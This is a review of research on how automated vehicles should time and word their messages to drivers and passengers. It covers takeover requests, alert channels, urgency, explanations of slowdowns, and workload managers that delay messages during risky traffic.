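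The significance levels are wrong too. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the messages had no real effect. For the feelings, the paper reports F(1,60) = 5.90 with p < 0.001, but the correct p is about 0.02. For the road-edge result, it reports F(1,60) = 6.92 with p < 0.01, but the correct p is about 0.011. Both results still pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

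A bigger limitation is that nobody in the experiment had to take over. The car did the emergency braking, so the students lost nothing by listening to a long message. A driver who has to steer round the obstacle has less time to do it if the message is long. The researchers also don't report a direct test of the combined message against silence, so their main finding is that "Car is braking" is a bad message on its own.

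### Cues that name the kind of manoeuvre

A generic takeover request only alerts the driver, while an informative one also gives some information about the hazard or the right response. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tested whether the extra information speeds up the response. Their 45 participants, with an average age of 23, watched videos of a self-driving car on an empty four-lane road. A cue appeared on the screen for three quarters of a second. An informative cue showed whether the participant would have to change lane or speed, and a generic cue did not. A sign then showed the target lane or speed, and the participant pressed a left or right button.

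People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after an informative cue and 628 after a generic one. They made mistakes about 1% of the time with both. A car at 120 km/h travels 1.4 metres in the 43 milliseconds saved.

The researchers also tested the effect of an interruption during the takeover, such as a phone call. In half of the trials, a string of letters appeared after the cue, and participants had to decide whether it was a real German word before they could respond to the sign. The informative cue saved 50 milliseconds without the interruption and 37 with it. Participants took 787 milliseconds to answer the word question after an informative cue, instead of 756, probably because they were already preparing for the driving task.

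Interruptions did not make the informative cue worse than the generic one, although Berger and colleagues had suspected they might, as happens in some laboratory studies of task switching. The researchers recommend informative requests, and suggest that the car mute incoming calls and music while it issues them. Participants had to answer every interruption, whereas people in a real car might ignore the phone altogether. But participants also knew that interruptions were coming, and the researchers expect surprises on the road to be more disruptive.

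### Plain signals can be faster

Chu, Lo and Huang (2026) found the opposite in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*. In their simulator experiment, 40 drivers took over from a Level 3 car at about 97 km/h. Roadworks blocked the middle lane, and the drivers had 4 to 7 seconds to brake and then move into the left or right lane, avoiding the cars there. Before each takeover, they were doing a puzzle on a screen.

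None of the drivers reported hearing loss, but half wore earplugs under noise-cancelling headphones that played white noise. There was no statistically significant difference in performance between the two halves, though the researchers warn that this doesn't prove they performed equally. The experiment also can't show how people would respond after years of hearing loss, when they may have learned to look around more.

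The more general finding is about the signals, none of which used sound:

- The plain signal was a red circle on the display, a vibration across the middle of the seat, or both.
- The instruction signal was an arrow pointing to the safer lane, a vibration moving in that direction, or both.
- The informative signal, which gave the driver a reason to avoid one lane, was a picture of a car approaching from behind on one side, a vibration travelling along that side of the seat, or both.

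Drivers first steered or braked 1.45 seconds after a plain signal, 1.61 seconds after an instruction and 1.58 seconds after an informative signal. They reacted roughly 0.13 to 0.16 seconds sooner to the plain signal, in which time a car at 120 km/h travels 4 to 5 metres.

Chu and colleagues review two smaller experiments that compared instructions with information about the hazard. Drivers responded slightly faster to instructions in one, which had 24 participants, and processed information about the hazard slightly faster in the other, which had 21. Neither difference was clearly significant, and Chu and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two types of message.

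### Why the two findings are compatible

Berger and colleagues began timing responses three quarters of a second after the cue appeared on the screen, so people could work out its meaning first. Chu and colleagues began timing when the signal appeared, so the measured response times included any time drivers spent decoding it.

Some signals also took more effort to decode than others. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the content made no significant difference to the first reaction when drivers only saw a picture, and the delays came with the seat vibrations. Drivers know what an arrow means, but they had only a 10-minute training session to learn what the vibration patterns meant. A red warning light is also familiar from ordinary cars, and Berger's participants had practised each task with feedback before working through 240 trials.

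The tasks differed too. Berger's participants couldn't prepare the right response unless they knew which task was coming, so the cue was useful from the start. Chu's drivers were told to brake first every time and then steer. They didn't need an arrow to know to brake, so the extra information could only help once they had to choose a lane. By the time they began to steer, the plain signal's overall lead was no longer statistically significant.

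This suggests a rule that neither experiment tested directly. If the right first move is always the same, a plain alarm is enough to prompt it. If the driver has to choose between moves, information about the choice is worth the extra time it takes to process, provided the driver understands it at once.

Arabian and colleagues found support for the second half of that rule in a Level 2 simulator. Drivers took over faster and better after warnings that indicated a direction than after warnings that didn't. They also reported less workload when the warning pointed to the free lane (average score 7.44) than when it pointed to the hazard (8.25). A spoken direction is much easier to understand than a new vibration pattern, but the driver still has to know whether it refers to the free lane or the hazard.

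### Sound, speech, vibration and display

Each channel has its own strengths and weaknesses. The table draws mainly on Campbell and colleagues' manual and on Chu and colleagues' experiment.

| Channel | What it can carry | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tone | Urgency, and the rough direction of the hazard if it comes from one side | Drivers must learn what it means; annoying |
| Familiar sound, such as a horn or skidding tyres | The kind of danger, with no learning | Drivers react more often to false alarms; annoying |
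| Speech | Actions, reasons and instructions | Takes time to hear; annoying if frequent |
| Seat vibration | An alert, or a direction | Patterns need learning; some drivers barely feel it |
| Display | Symbols, text and directions, which can stay visible | Useless to a driver who is looking elsewhere |

The U.S. Department of Transportation advises designers to use simple tones or familiar sounds when drivers must respond immediately. Campbell and colleagues agree that speech is usually slower. Some simulator studies found that drivers react fastest to familiar sounds, but in one of them drivers were also more likely to respond to false alarms that used these sounds. The sound of skidding tyres, for example, may make drivers react before they have checked for a hazard.

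Vibration alone may not convince the driver that there is any danger. In an experiment for NHTSA, participants sorted signals by what they seemed to mean, and the most common category for every vibration was a social notification, like a message arriving on a phone.

A display is least effective when the driver isn't looking at it, as is usually the case when they are reading. Earlier comparisons found that drivers took over about 1.4 seconds sooner when a request reached them through sound or vibration than through sight alone. *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) also found that the best takeover requests included a nonvisual signal. Its three experiments used prototype cars in traffic on closed tracks, which makes them a useful check on the simulator results.

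Campbell and colleagues report that drivers notice more warnings and brake sooner when the warnings are projected onto the windscreen. They recommend showing the warning only during the emergency. In one experiment, though, drivers looked down at the display more often after an unexpected hazard had passed, apparently searching for an explanation that had already disappeared.

### Combining channels

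Drivers respond faster when a signal reaches them through more than one sense. Chu and colleagues' averages, across all three kinds of content, show the size of the effect:

| Signal | First steering or brake input | Steering wheel turned by 2 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Display only | 1.61 s | 2.50 s |
| Seat vibration only | 1.65 s | 2.55 s |
| Display and vibration | 1.38 s | 2.13 s |

With the combined signal, drivers started steering about 0.4 seconds earlier, or 13 metres at 120 km/h. Using a plain signal instead of an informative one improved reaction time by less than half as much, so in this experiment the channel mattered more than the content.

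The researchers explain the gain partly by attention, since people can take in something they see and something they feel with less interference than two things they see. A driver who misses one signal may also still notice the other. They cite an experiment that compared all seven combinations of display, sound and vibration, in which drivers responded fastest to all three at once. Gundappa and colleagues describe a similar result for sound. Drivers reacted faster and kept their lane better when a tone accompanied flashing icons than when they saw the icons alone. Their review also found that annoyance rises with the number of channels, especially when vibration is the third.

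Signals that arrive together help, but playing one sound before another can waste time. Campbell and colleagues advise against sounding a tone before a spoken warning unless tests show a benefit, because drivers don't respond any faster and may respond more slowly. In Gundappa and colleagues' design, a beep and about 1.5 seconds of silence preceded every message. A car with only 7 seconds to work with has no time for that silence. If it needs both a tone and speech, it would do better to use a very short tone, or to rely on the vibration and display to alert the driver.

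In experiments for NHTSA, a non-urgent message shortly before a warning didn't necessarily slow drivers' responses to the warning, but drivers tended to respond faster when the gap between the two was longer. There was also some evidence that drivers respond less well when both signals use the same sense. A car that speaks its early notice might therefore use vibration and a display for the takeover request.

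### Conveying urgency

Drivers judge urgency from how a signal sounds as well as from what it means. According to Campbell and colleagues, a tone seems more urgent when it pulses quickly (about 6 times a second instead of 1.5), when its pitch is high (about 800 hertz instead of 200) and when it starts abruptly. Designers can make speech sound more urgent with a faster rate, a higher pitch and a stronger word, such as "Danger" instead of "Caution".

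A more urgent warning isn't always better. In a simulated-driving experiment that the manual cites, Baldwin and May gave drivers collision warnings that paired "Caution" or "Danger" with a high or low volume. Drivers crashed least when they heard "Caution" loudly or "Danger" quietly, and most when they heard "Danger" loudly. A signal that seems too urgent for the situation can startle people or make them overreact. Pairing a strong word with a moderate volume also avoids some of the annoyance of a loud alarm.

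In an experiment for NHTSA, participants rated louder signals as easier to notice and more urgent, but also more annoying. Louder signals helped most in heavy rain or with a window open.

Campbell and colleagues recommend a warning at least 15 decibels above the level at which background noise would drown it out, and no louder than 90 decibels. In a noisy vehicle, it may be impossible to meet both limits. If the noise would drown out anything quieter than 80 decibels, for example, the warning would have to be at least 95 decibels. In that case, they recommend silencing the radio and fans while the warning plays. Berger and colleagues also advise muting calls and music.

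### Do faster reactions mean better manoeuvres?

Most of the experiments so far compare signals by how quickly drivers react, so it matters whether drivers who react quickly also drive well. Chu and colleagues measured the strongest acceleration in any direction during the manoeuvre, where a lower figure means a smoother takeover. With the display and vibration together, drivers reacted fastest to the plain signal but manoeuvred most abruptly. Their acceleration peaked at 9.08 metres per second squared on average, compared with 8.12 after an instruction and 7.60 after an informative signal. A peak of 9.08 is close to the limit of tyre grip on a dry road, so those drivers had little grip to spare.

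Chu and colleagues think drivers who know where the other cars are can plan the manoeuvre before they start it. But sometimes only full braking will avoid a crash, so how hard a manoeuvre was is better evidence of how prepared the driver was than of how safe the driver was.

Time pressure can also make drivers react faster but less safely. Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanghavi and others in which drivers reacted fastest when they had 3 seconds, but most safely and with the least effort when they had 7. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the first seconds after a takeover and concludes that reaction time, and whether the driver's eyes are on the road, only weakly predict how well people control the car afterward.

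But speed and quality can improve together, as they did when Arabian and colleagues gave drivers a direction. The reason the driver reacted sooner seems to matter. Useful information can save time the driver would have spent searching, and then the manoeuvre improves as well. An alarm or a short time budget, however, can get the driver to act before they know what to do.

Drivers' opinions of a message are not a reliable substitute for measuring how well they drive with it. The students in Koo and colleagues' study felt worst about the combined message but stayed on the road best with it. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), a review of how cars should interpret and respond to their drivers, cautions that people can rate takeover information more highly without having better situation awareness.

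Chu and colleagues suggest using a simple display and vibration when time is short, and a more informative message when it isn't. This is plausible, but they didn't compare different time budgets, so their data don't show at what point a car should switch between the two.

In Situation A, the car has 7 seconds, which is enough for three or four words at most, and only if it accepts a 3-second buffer. It could start braking at once, vibrate the seat, show a symbol for the blocked lane and say only "Obstacle ahead". If it is sure that the left lane is free, an arrow pointing there could spare the driver from searching for a way out. If it isn't sure, a plain alarm would be safer, because the arrow could send the driver into another car.

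## Should the car explain routine slowdowns, and before or after they happen?

In Situation B, the gentle slowdown for traffic, the car has plenty of time to say a full sentence, but it would have to do so very often.

*NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often drivers slow down. The researchers recorded 35 experienced drivers, five of them driving instructors, on a 14.5-kilometre route through Brisbane. Each drove manually for about 40 minutes and explained their actions. Of the 2,050 events in the dataset, 976 were slowdowns, which is about 28 per driver, or one every minute and a half. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers counted only slowdowns that somebody in the car thought worth discussing.

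### Which events people want explained

In *To Explain or Not to Explain*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) showed 18 people 38 short dashcam clips without explanations and asked them to imagine being passengers. After each clip, the participants rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation was.

The average rating was 2.27 for one clip and 8.22 for another, so people wanted some events explained much more than others. To find out which, the researchers labelled the clips by type of event and calculated how strongly each type correlated with the ratings. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

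| Type of event | Correlation with the need for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Near crash | 0.18 |
| Merging or changing lanes | 0.12 |
| Slowing down | 0.11 |
| Parking | 0.10 |
| Pedestrians | 0.02 |
| Stop sign | 0.01 |

These correlations are all weak. Even the near-crash label accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the ratings. One reason is that people rated the same clip differently, with an average standard deviation of about 3 points. The clips also came from a collection of braking events, so there may have been too few without braking to show how much slowing down matters.

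Shen and colleagues had expected people to want explanations mainly when the car lost speed, but clips of a car slowing for a stop sign got no higher ratings than the rest. They suggest that people want an explanation when the car does something unexpected. A passenger expects a car to stop at a stop sign, but not to brake hard on a clear road. The researchers left this idea for later work to test, and their clips can't separate surprise from danger, since a near crash involves both.

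People agreed most about a clip in which the car braked suddenly and least about one in which it gradually sped up. This makes routine driving harder to design for than emergencies, because whatever the car does will be wrong for some of the people in it. Some of the disagreement was related to how people drive. Drivers the researchers classed as aggressive, for example because they usually drove well over the speed limit, gave ratings 18% lower on average than cautious drivers did.

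People who paid closer attention to a clip wanted an explanation slightly more (a correlation of 0.19), perhaps because they noticed more things that puzzled them.

### How drivers explain their own slowdowns

The drivers in Brisbane used a median of 13 words to explain an action during the drive, and 19 in interviews afterwards, with a video to remind them. At 150 words a minute, 13 words take 5.2 seconds to say, so a car that explained 28 slowdowns at that length would talk for nearly two and a half minutes of a 40-minute trip.

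Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues also had annotators mark which parts of situation awareness each explanation covered. Of the explanations drivers gave on the road, 89% included something the driver had perceived, 94% included what it meant for the driving, and 69% included what might happen next. In the paper's example, which has all three, the light was turning amber, so the driver had to slow down, and the car close behind might not stop in time.

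The figure for anticipation is uncertain. When three annotators labelled the same sample, two found anticipation in 72% and 60% of the explanations, and the third in only 13%. But even the lower figures suggest that some explanations include what will happen next, which car messages usually leave out. For example, "Traffic ahead" gives the reason for a slowdown but not whether it will last ten seconds or ten minutes.

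*From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary* (2022) describes the order of a driver's spoken comments. The driver usually named what was on the road first, then announced the plan. General remarks, such as those about the buildings or the road layout, came only after the manoeuvre, when the car was moving steadily. A car that copied this order would give the reason before the action, as in "Traffic ahead. Slowing down." This would fit Koo and colleagues' finding that steering was worst with the action message alone.

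These recordings show how drivers explain themselves when researchers ask them to, but not what people like to hear. A researcher prompted the drivers only after they had finished the manoeuvre and when it was safe, so the dataset can't show whether they would have spoken before acting.

### Before the slowdown or after it

Shen and colleagues asked 18 people where they would sit in an ordinary car, an automated car, and an automated car that explained itself, and concluded that explanations make people trust the car more. Of those who would change seats in the automated car, 87.5% said it was because they didn't fully trust it. Of those who would change again if the car explained itself, 83.3% said it was because they felt more relaxed. With so few participants, these percentages could mean seven people out of eight and five out of six, and the participants only imagined the explanations.

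A simulator experiment gave a less favourable result. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes, with three unexpected events in each, such as heavy traffic or an approaching police car. The drives differed in how the car explained what it did:

- In one drive, it gave no explanations.
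- In another, it explained each action 7 seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
- In another, it explained within a second after acting, for example "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes."
- In another, it gave its reason and asked for permission, for example "Vehicle with hazard lights ahead, slow down?"

People rated their trust highest when the car explained itself before acting. Trust was significantly higher than with silence (p = 0.013), an explanation afterwards (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). Explanations afterwards were no better than silence, and when the researchers averaged the drives with explanations before and after, trust was not significantly higher than in the silent drive (p = 0.48).

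Neither anxiety (p = 0.67) nor workload (p = 0.09) differed significantly between the four drives. Du and colleagues think the explanations didn't reduce anxiety because people in a Level 4 car have no driving to do and so less to worry about. They point out that an explanation beforehand did reduce anxiety in an earlier experiment by Koo's group, where people controlled the car.

In an interview for Newman's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, compared the result to meeting a friend. A friend who turns up late with an excuse may limit the damage to your trust, but you may trust them more than before if they call ahead to say they are running late. An early explanation also gives people time to brace for what the car is about to do.

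When people ranked the four drives by how much they trusted the car, they put the car that asked for permission about level with the one that explained beforehand. On the questionnaire, though, they trusted the car that asked less and thought it less intelligent. The researchers suggest that a car that asks what to do may seem unable to decide for itself. Approving 28 or more slowdowns in a trip would also be a lot of work.

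The study tested each type of message with a different set of events. The car that explained afterwards had to avoid a truck that had stopped abruptly, while the car that explained beforehand slowed behind an oversized vehicle, so some of the difference in trust could come from the truck. The paper also concludes that people preferred explanations beforehand to explanations afterwards, but it reports significant differences in preference only in comparisons with the silent car and the car that asked for permission.

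The early explanation also required knowing about the event 7 seconds ahead. That is reasonable for a queue in live traffic data or a slowdown the car plans itself, but it isn't possible when the car in front brakes. Du and colleagues tested only two moments, 7 seconds before and up to a second after, so their data don't show whether one or two seconds' notice would have worked as well.

The advice to explain early is limited, because people want explanations most for sudden and unexpected events, which a car is least able to announce in advance. For those events, the car can only explain afterwards or say nothing.

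### What an explanation afterwards is good for

Du and colleagues review a 2018 experiment by Körber, Prasch and Bengler that tested late explanations on people who did have to drive. Forty people in a simulator went through three takeover requests whose causes varied in how obvious they were. Half heard the reason for each request afterwards, and the other half heard no explanation.

The explanations did not raise trust in the car or acceptance of it. Trust fell in the group that heard them after a takeover caused by roadworks, while it stayed the same in the other group. But the people who heard the explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and why they had had to take over.

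Du and colleagues read this as support for their own result, since the earlier experiments that found higher trust had all explained things in advance. They seem right about trust, but understanding may be the better aim. A driver who learns that the car can't cope with roadworks ought to trust it less near roadworks, so a fall in trust could mean that the explanation worked. We can't tell from ratings whether feeling that they understand the car makes drivers any better at the next takeover.

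There is also a practical argument for explaining a takeover afterward, since a sentence about the cause demands little of the driver's attention once the car is stable again.

### How much detail

When there is time, the car could give very specific explanations. *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) tested whether specificity helps. Its 39 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and took two rides of about four minutes in a simulated Level 4 car.

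In one ride the car was deliberately vague, calling every traffic light a "traffic sign", every pedestrian a "road user" and everything else that moved a "vehicle". In the other ride it gave details, such as the colour of the light or that a cyclist had stopped. The two versions were about equally long, so the experiment compares vague with precise wording rather than short with long messages. For example, "Stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" and "Stopping because traffic light is red on my lane" both have nine words.

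| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe | 4.89 | 4.93 | 0.87 |
| Felt anxious | 2.81 | 2.79 | 0.42 |
| Felt like taking over control | 2.79 | 3.31 | 0.037 |

The details made people feel more like taking over, though the average stayed below the middle of the scale. They didn't make people feel safer or calmer. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that specific explanations let passengers follow the car's reasoning, compare it with what they would have done, and object. One participant wrote that some of the car's decisions and reasons didn't match their own.

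The evidence for this effect is weaker than it looks. The researchers write that they corrected for running several tests, but 0.037 is the uncorrected p-value. Multiplying it by three, for the three outcomes, gives 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also programmed one mistake into the specific ride, in which the car called another car a van, and this may have made some people want to take over.

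Omeiza and colleagues conclude that both kinds of explanation reassure passengers, but their study can't show this because it had no ride without explanations. They left one out because earlier work had found explanations helpful, but Du and colleagues' experiment suggests that explanations aren't always better than silence.

Still, some people found the vague wording strange, and one said that hearing "sign" instead of the colour of the light made them doubt the car's actions a little, even when those actions were correct. A vague message is also harder to check. If the car says it is stopping for a sign, a passenger who sees a green light can't tell whether the car has misread the light or seen something else.

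The number of messages may matter more than the wording. The specific ride had 22 explanations in 256 seconds, or about one every 12 seconds. People had nothing else to listen to on that short ride, and they might not accept messages that often on a daily commute.

In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang tested 39 people in a simulator of a Level 3 car, whose driver may have to take over. They preferred more information, but the results suggested that it might slow their responses to hazards.

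Well-designed explanations can help in partly automated cars too. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) reports that explanations built around the levels of situation awareness helped people understand unexpected situations and judge the car's behaviour accurately. They also increased trust and acceptance. However, people want explanations in unexpected situations anyway.

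### Showing what the car perceives

The car can show people what it has detected instead of speaking. Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What and When to Explain*, using mixed reality to add computer graphics to what passengers saw from real cars on the road. The graphics showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either all the time or only when the traffic was risky.

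Showing passengers what the car perceived made it seem easier to use, safer and more trustworthy. It also improved their situation awareness without adding mental effort. The graphics had these effects without giving reasons, perhaps because a passenger who can see both the road and that the car has detected the lorry in front doesn't need to be told why the car is slowing down.

The researchers also found that estimated traffic risk could be used to time explanations, particularly when passengers were getting too much information. Atakishiyev and colleagues report that people in this study preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to constant explanations. They suggest that the car speak up when driving conditions change substantially, a sensor fails or the driver needs to take over, but they don't list gentle slowdowns.

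This is the strongest evidence here in one respect, because the passengers felt real braking and saw real traffic. It applies less directly to speech, because people can't choose when to hear a sentence the way they can choose when to look at a picture. A picture on an ordinary dashboard screen is also less convenient than graphics shown in front of a person's eyes.

### Speaking, waiting or staying silent

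Hamid and colleagues directly compared talking with silence. Their 41 passengers experienced six events twice each in the simulated Level 4 car. In one set of rides, the car spoke as soon as anything happened. In the other, a selective car spoke at once, spoke 20 seconds later or said nothing, as the researchers had decided beforehand. The words and voice were the same whenever both cars spoke. After each event, passengers gave ratings from 1 to 7.

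On average, passengers found the selective car's behaviour more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50) and much less interrupting (2.14 against 3.71). They trusted its decisions about when to speak just as much (4.96 against 4.95), but found the selective car less useful (3.71 against 4.51). The table shows the ratings for each event, with the car that always spoke at once first and the selective car second.

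| Event, and what the passenger was doing | Selective car | Appropriate | Interrupting | Useful | Trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle; phone task with breaks | Spoke at once | 6.05 / 6.07 | 1.90 / 2.46* | 5.88 / 5.93 | 5.88 / 5.56 |
| Later arrival time; phone task with breaks | Spoke 20 s later | 4.17 / 5.20* | 4.02 / 2.56* | 3.98 / 4.22 | 4.44 / 4.88 |
| Blocked drop-off point; watching a video | Spoke 20 s later | 4.05 / 5.00* | 4.34 / 2.51* | 5.10 / 4.78 | 4.73 / 5.00 |
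| Mild slowdown; watching a video | Silent | 3.68 / 5.20* | 4.39 / 2.20* | 3.56 / 2.44* | 4.29 / 4.98 |
| Pedestrian crossing; watching the road | Silent | 4.66 / 4.46 | 3.68 / 1.49* | 4.71 / 2.39* | 5.29 / 4.63 |
| Roadworks; watching the road | Silent | 4.37 / 4.61 | 3.90 / 1.63* | 3.85 / 2.51* | 5.05 / 4.71 |

*Statistically significant difference.

The mild slowdown is Situation B with a passenger instead of a driver. Of the six messages, passengers rated the spoken explanation of the slowdown the least appropriate (3.68) and the most interrupting (4.39). They rated silence 5.20 for appropriateness, the biggest improvement in the table. They did find the explanation more useful than silence (3.56 against 2.44), but 3.56 is below the middle of the scale, and it's hard to know what people mean when they rate how useful a silence was.

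Silence worked less well for the pedestrian and the roadworks. Passengers felt less interrupted, but they found silence no more appropriate than speech, even though they were watching the road and could see both events. Hamid and colleagues conclude that the car shouldn't stay silent merely because an event is visible. The passengers who watched a video could see less of the road, yet they were happy not to hear about the slowdown. An event's importance seems to have affected passengers' preferences more than its visibility did.

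That comparison is limited because each event was paired with only one activity. Participants experienced the mild slowdown only while watching a video, so they may have preferred silence partly because an explanation would interrupt it. Nobody heard the explanation 20 seconds later either, though by then it would probably have been pointless. Delaying messages about the arrival time and the drop-off point worked because that information was still useful.

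The emergency vehicle provides a check on the ratings because both cars gave the same message at the same moment. Passengers still rated the selective car's message 0.56 points more interrupting. Perhaps a voice stands out more in a car that is usually quiet, or perhaps the ratings vary this much by chance. Silence during the slowdown changed the interruption rating by 2.19 points, which is far too much for either to explain.

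When passengers also rated the car as a whole after each set of rides, they found the selective car much less disruptive (2.02 against 3.98), but not significantly more appropriate, trustworthy or satisfying.

### When silence looks like a mistake

Some passengers liked the silence because they didn't need the car to describe things they could see through the windscreen. Others thought it might mean the car had missed something. One said that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event", and another trusted the car least when it was silent.

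The more people trusted automated cars before the experiment, the more appropriate they found the selective car compared with the one that always spoke. The correlation was 0.79, which is very high for this kind of study, and it means that the averages in the table combine two groups of people who want different things. All of the passengers were between 19 and 30, and 33 of the 41 had never been in an automated car, so they may have needed more reassurance than people who ride in one every week.

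The pupils of passengers who were watching the road also widened more when the car was silent. Hamid and colleagues take this to mean that people still responded to the events without hearing about them. But pupils also tend to widen when people are startled or have to think harder, so unexplained events may have been a little more unsettling, and pupil size alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

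As a compromise, several passengers suggested that the car briefly acknowledge an important event and give the details later or not at all, which the researchers also recommend. An explanation normally shows that the car has noticed something and tells people why it is acting. The compromise would separate these two functions, and a symbol or a very short phrase is enough for the first. Kim and colleagues' graphics showed what the car had noticed without any speech, although nobody has tested them with the silent car in Hamid and colleagues' experiment.

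### What passengers like and what drivers need

Nearly all of this evidence comes from passengers. Shen and colleagues' participants imagined being passengers, and those of Omeiza, Kim and Hamid rode as passengers. Du and colleagues call their participants drivers but told them they couldn't take control once the automation was on. Only the experiments by Wang, Körber's group and Koo's group involved people who had to drive or might have to.

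The evidence on Level 4 passengers is fairly consistent. They don't want to hear about gentle slowdowns, especially when they are busy, but they do want to hear about risky or unexpected events, preferably before the car acts.

Level 2 drivers can usually see the reason for a slowdown, but not whether the car has detected the same vehicle they have. A display like the one Kim and colleagues tested could show them this, and they could check it without hearing a spoken explanation at every queue. More trust isn't necessarily good at this level either, since a driver who trusts the car too much may stop checking.

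The hardest case is the Level 3 driver who is reading a book. A passenger who doesn't know why the car slowed down misses little, but a driver who still doesn't know when asked to take over has to work out the traffic situation from scratch. This is a reason to tell the driver about some slowdowns that a passenger would rather not hear about. However, Wang's results suggest that extra information could slow the driver's response. No experiment here measured whether drivers took over better after hearing explanations of routine slowdowns.

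Until someone does, a sensible design for Situation B would be to keep the detected traffic on the display and say nothing while the car slows gently behind a visible queue. The car would speak if the slowdown was likely to surprise the driver, for instance on a clear road with a queue round the next bend. It could then say "Queue ahead, slowing down" about 7 seconds before it braked. If it had to brake without notice, it could give the reason once the road was calm again. Drivers who wanted more or less information could change the setting.

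## When the driver is busy, should a message wait?

In Situation C, the car has a non-urgent message for a driver who is occupied. Holding the message for a few seconds does little harm if it will still be useful afterwards. But the driver may be busy with the road, or with something else while the car drives, and a car that can't distinguish the two will hold messages at the wrong times.

A message that arrives while a driver is turning across traffic or reacting to a car that has cut in may delay their braking. Interrupting a film in a Level 3 car doesn't carry this risk, because the car is doing the braking. The driver only loses track of the plot, though if that happens often they may switch the messages off. A film can also last for the whole trip, so a message that waits for it to end may never arrive.

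### Why interruptions cost less at natural breaks

People have to remember things while they work, such as the start of a sentence they are reading or the gap in traffic they are aiming for. If a message interrupts them, they must either keep these things in mind while they deal with it or reconstruct them afterwards. They have less to remember at the end of a chapter or after a lane change, so an interruption then is less disruptive.

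*Is Now A Good Time?* (Semmens, Martelaro and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on interruptions at computers. Czerwinski and others found that instant messages disrupted people's main task less when they were well timed. McFarlane compared interrupting people at once, at fixed intervals, after signalling that a message was waiting, or when the system judged that they could cope. People did best on both the main task and the interruption when the system signalled first or took their workload into account.

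A car could show a small symbol and let the driver ask for the message, or its software could choose when to deliver it.

### How a workload manager works

A workload manager is software that decides when to give the driver a message. It estimates how busy the driver is, sorts the waiting messages by urgency, and lets urgent ones through. It holds the rest until the estimated workload falls, or for a fixed time after a demanding event.

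In the 1990s, the Dutch psychologist Willem Verwey worked on some of the earliest systems for estimating a driver's workload. His experiments on real roads suggested that workload depends largely on the road situation, such as whether the car is on a roundabout or a straight motorway. A car could therefore roughly estimate workload from where it was, without measuring the driver.

According to Semmens and colleagues, designers built most of the systems that followed from models of the driver and car, and tested them on people only afterwards. These systems mostly blocked phone and entertainment functions while the car was moving, and queued messages by priority so that warnings didn't overlap.

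Teh, Jamson and Carsten's *Design characteristics of a workload manager to aid drivers in safety-critical situations* (2018) cites work by Tijerina and others in which drivers still braked quickly when they were locked out of a task before starting it. But Tijerina's group advised against locking a task already under way, because drivers then spend effort working out why it stopped.

### Holding messages during a cut-in

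Teh and colleagues tested a manager that reacts to traffic from moment to moment. They put 44 drivers in a moving simulator, 26 of them aged 25 to 49 and 18 aged 60 to 72. The participants drove manually in the middle lane of a motorway at 65 mph (about 105 km/h). Occasionally, a car from a neighbouring lane pulled in about 5 metres ahead. In the researchers' earlier work, cut-ins at this distance had raised drivers' workload the most, while those beyond 20 metres hadn't changed it.

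Meanwhile, text messages appeared on the instrument panel for 2.5 seconds each, with a beep. Drivers had to say "yes" if the message was about the car, such as "Coolant level low", and "no" if it wasn't, such as "Heavy traffic ahead".

Everyone drove for 35 minutes with the manager and 35 minutes without it. In some trials, six messages ran one after another, and the other car cut in during the fourth. In the rest, three messages began just as the other car started to change lanes.

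With the manager on, the remaining messages waited for 12 or 21 seconds. These delays came from an earlier study, which found that drivers' workload took at least 12 seconds to return to normal after a cut-in, and 21 seconds on average. When a run of messages had already started, the researchers used only the 12-second delay so that drivers could finish soon.

| Measure | Manager off | Manager on |
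|---|---|---|
| Time to brake, messages already running | 1.917 s | 1.714 s |
| Collisions, messages already running | 26 | 2 |
| Collisions, messages starting with the cut-in | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong or missed answers, messages already running | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| Workload from 1 to 10, messages starting with the cut-in | 5.7 | 4.4 (12 s delay), 3.9 (21 s delay) |

When messages were already running, drivers braked 0.203 seconds sooner with the manager on. A car at that speed travels about 6 metres in that time. The paper's text gives the difference as 0.263 seconds, which doesn't match its own averages. Across both kinds of trial, drivers took about 2.04 seconds to brake without the manager and 1.66 seconds with it, so the benefit was apparently larger when the messages and the cut-in began together.

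The researchers didn't test the collision counts statistically because there were too few. The pattern is still striking, and younger drivers had 85% of the collisions that happened without the manager. Older drivers missed more of the messages, and the researchers think they gave up on them to concentrate on the road. (The paper's table lists the 2 collisions with the manager on as 0.01% of events, but they are about 1% of the 176.)

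Waiting also made drivers less likely to miss the messages. Drivers who have to brake may ignore the display, so showing a message during a cut-in can be ineffective as well as dangerous. The 21-second delay didn't reduce workload significantly more than the 12-second one, and Teh and colleagues consider 12 seconds suitable for all the close cut-ins they tested.

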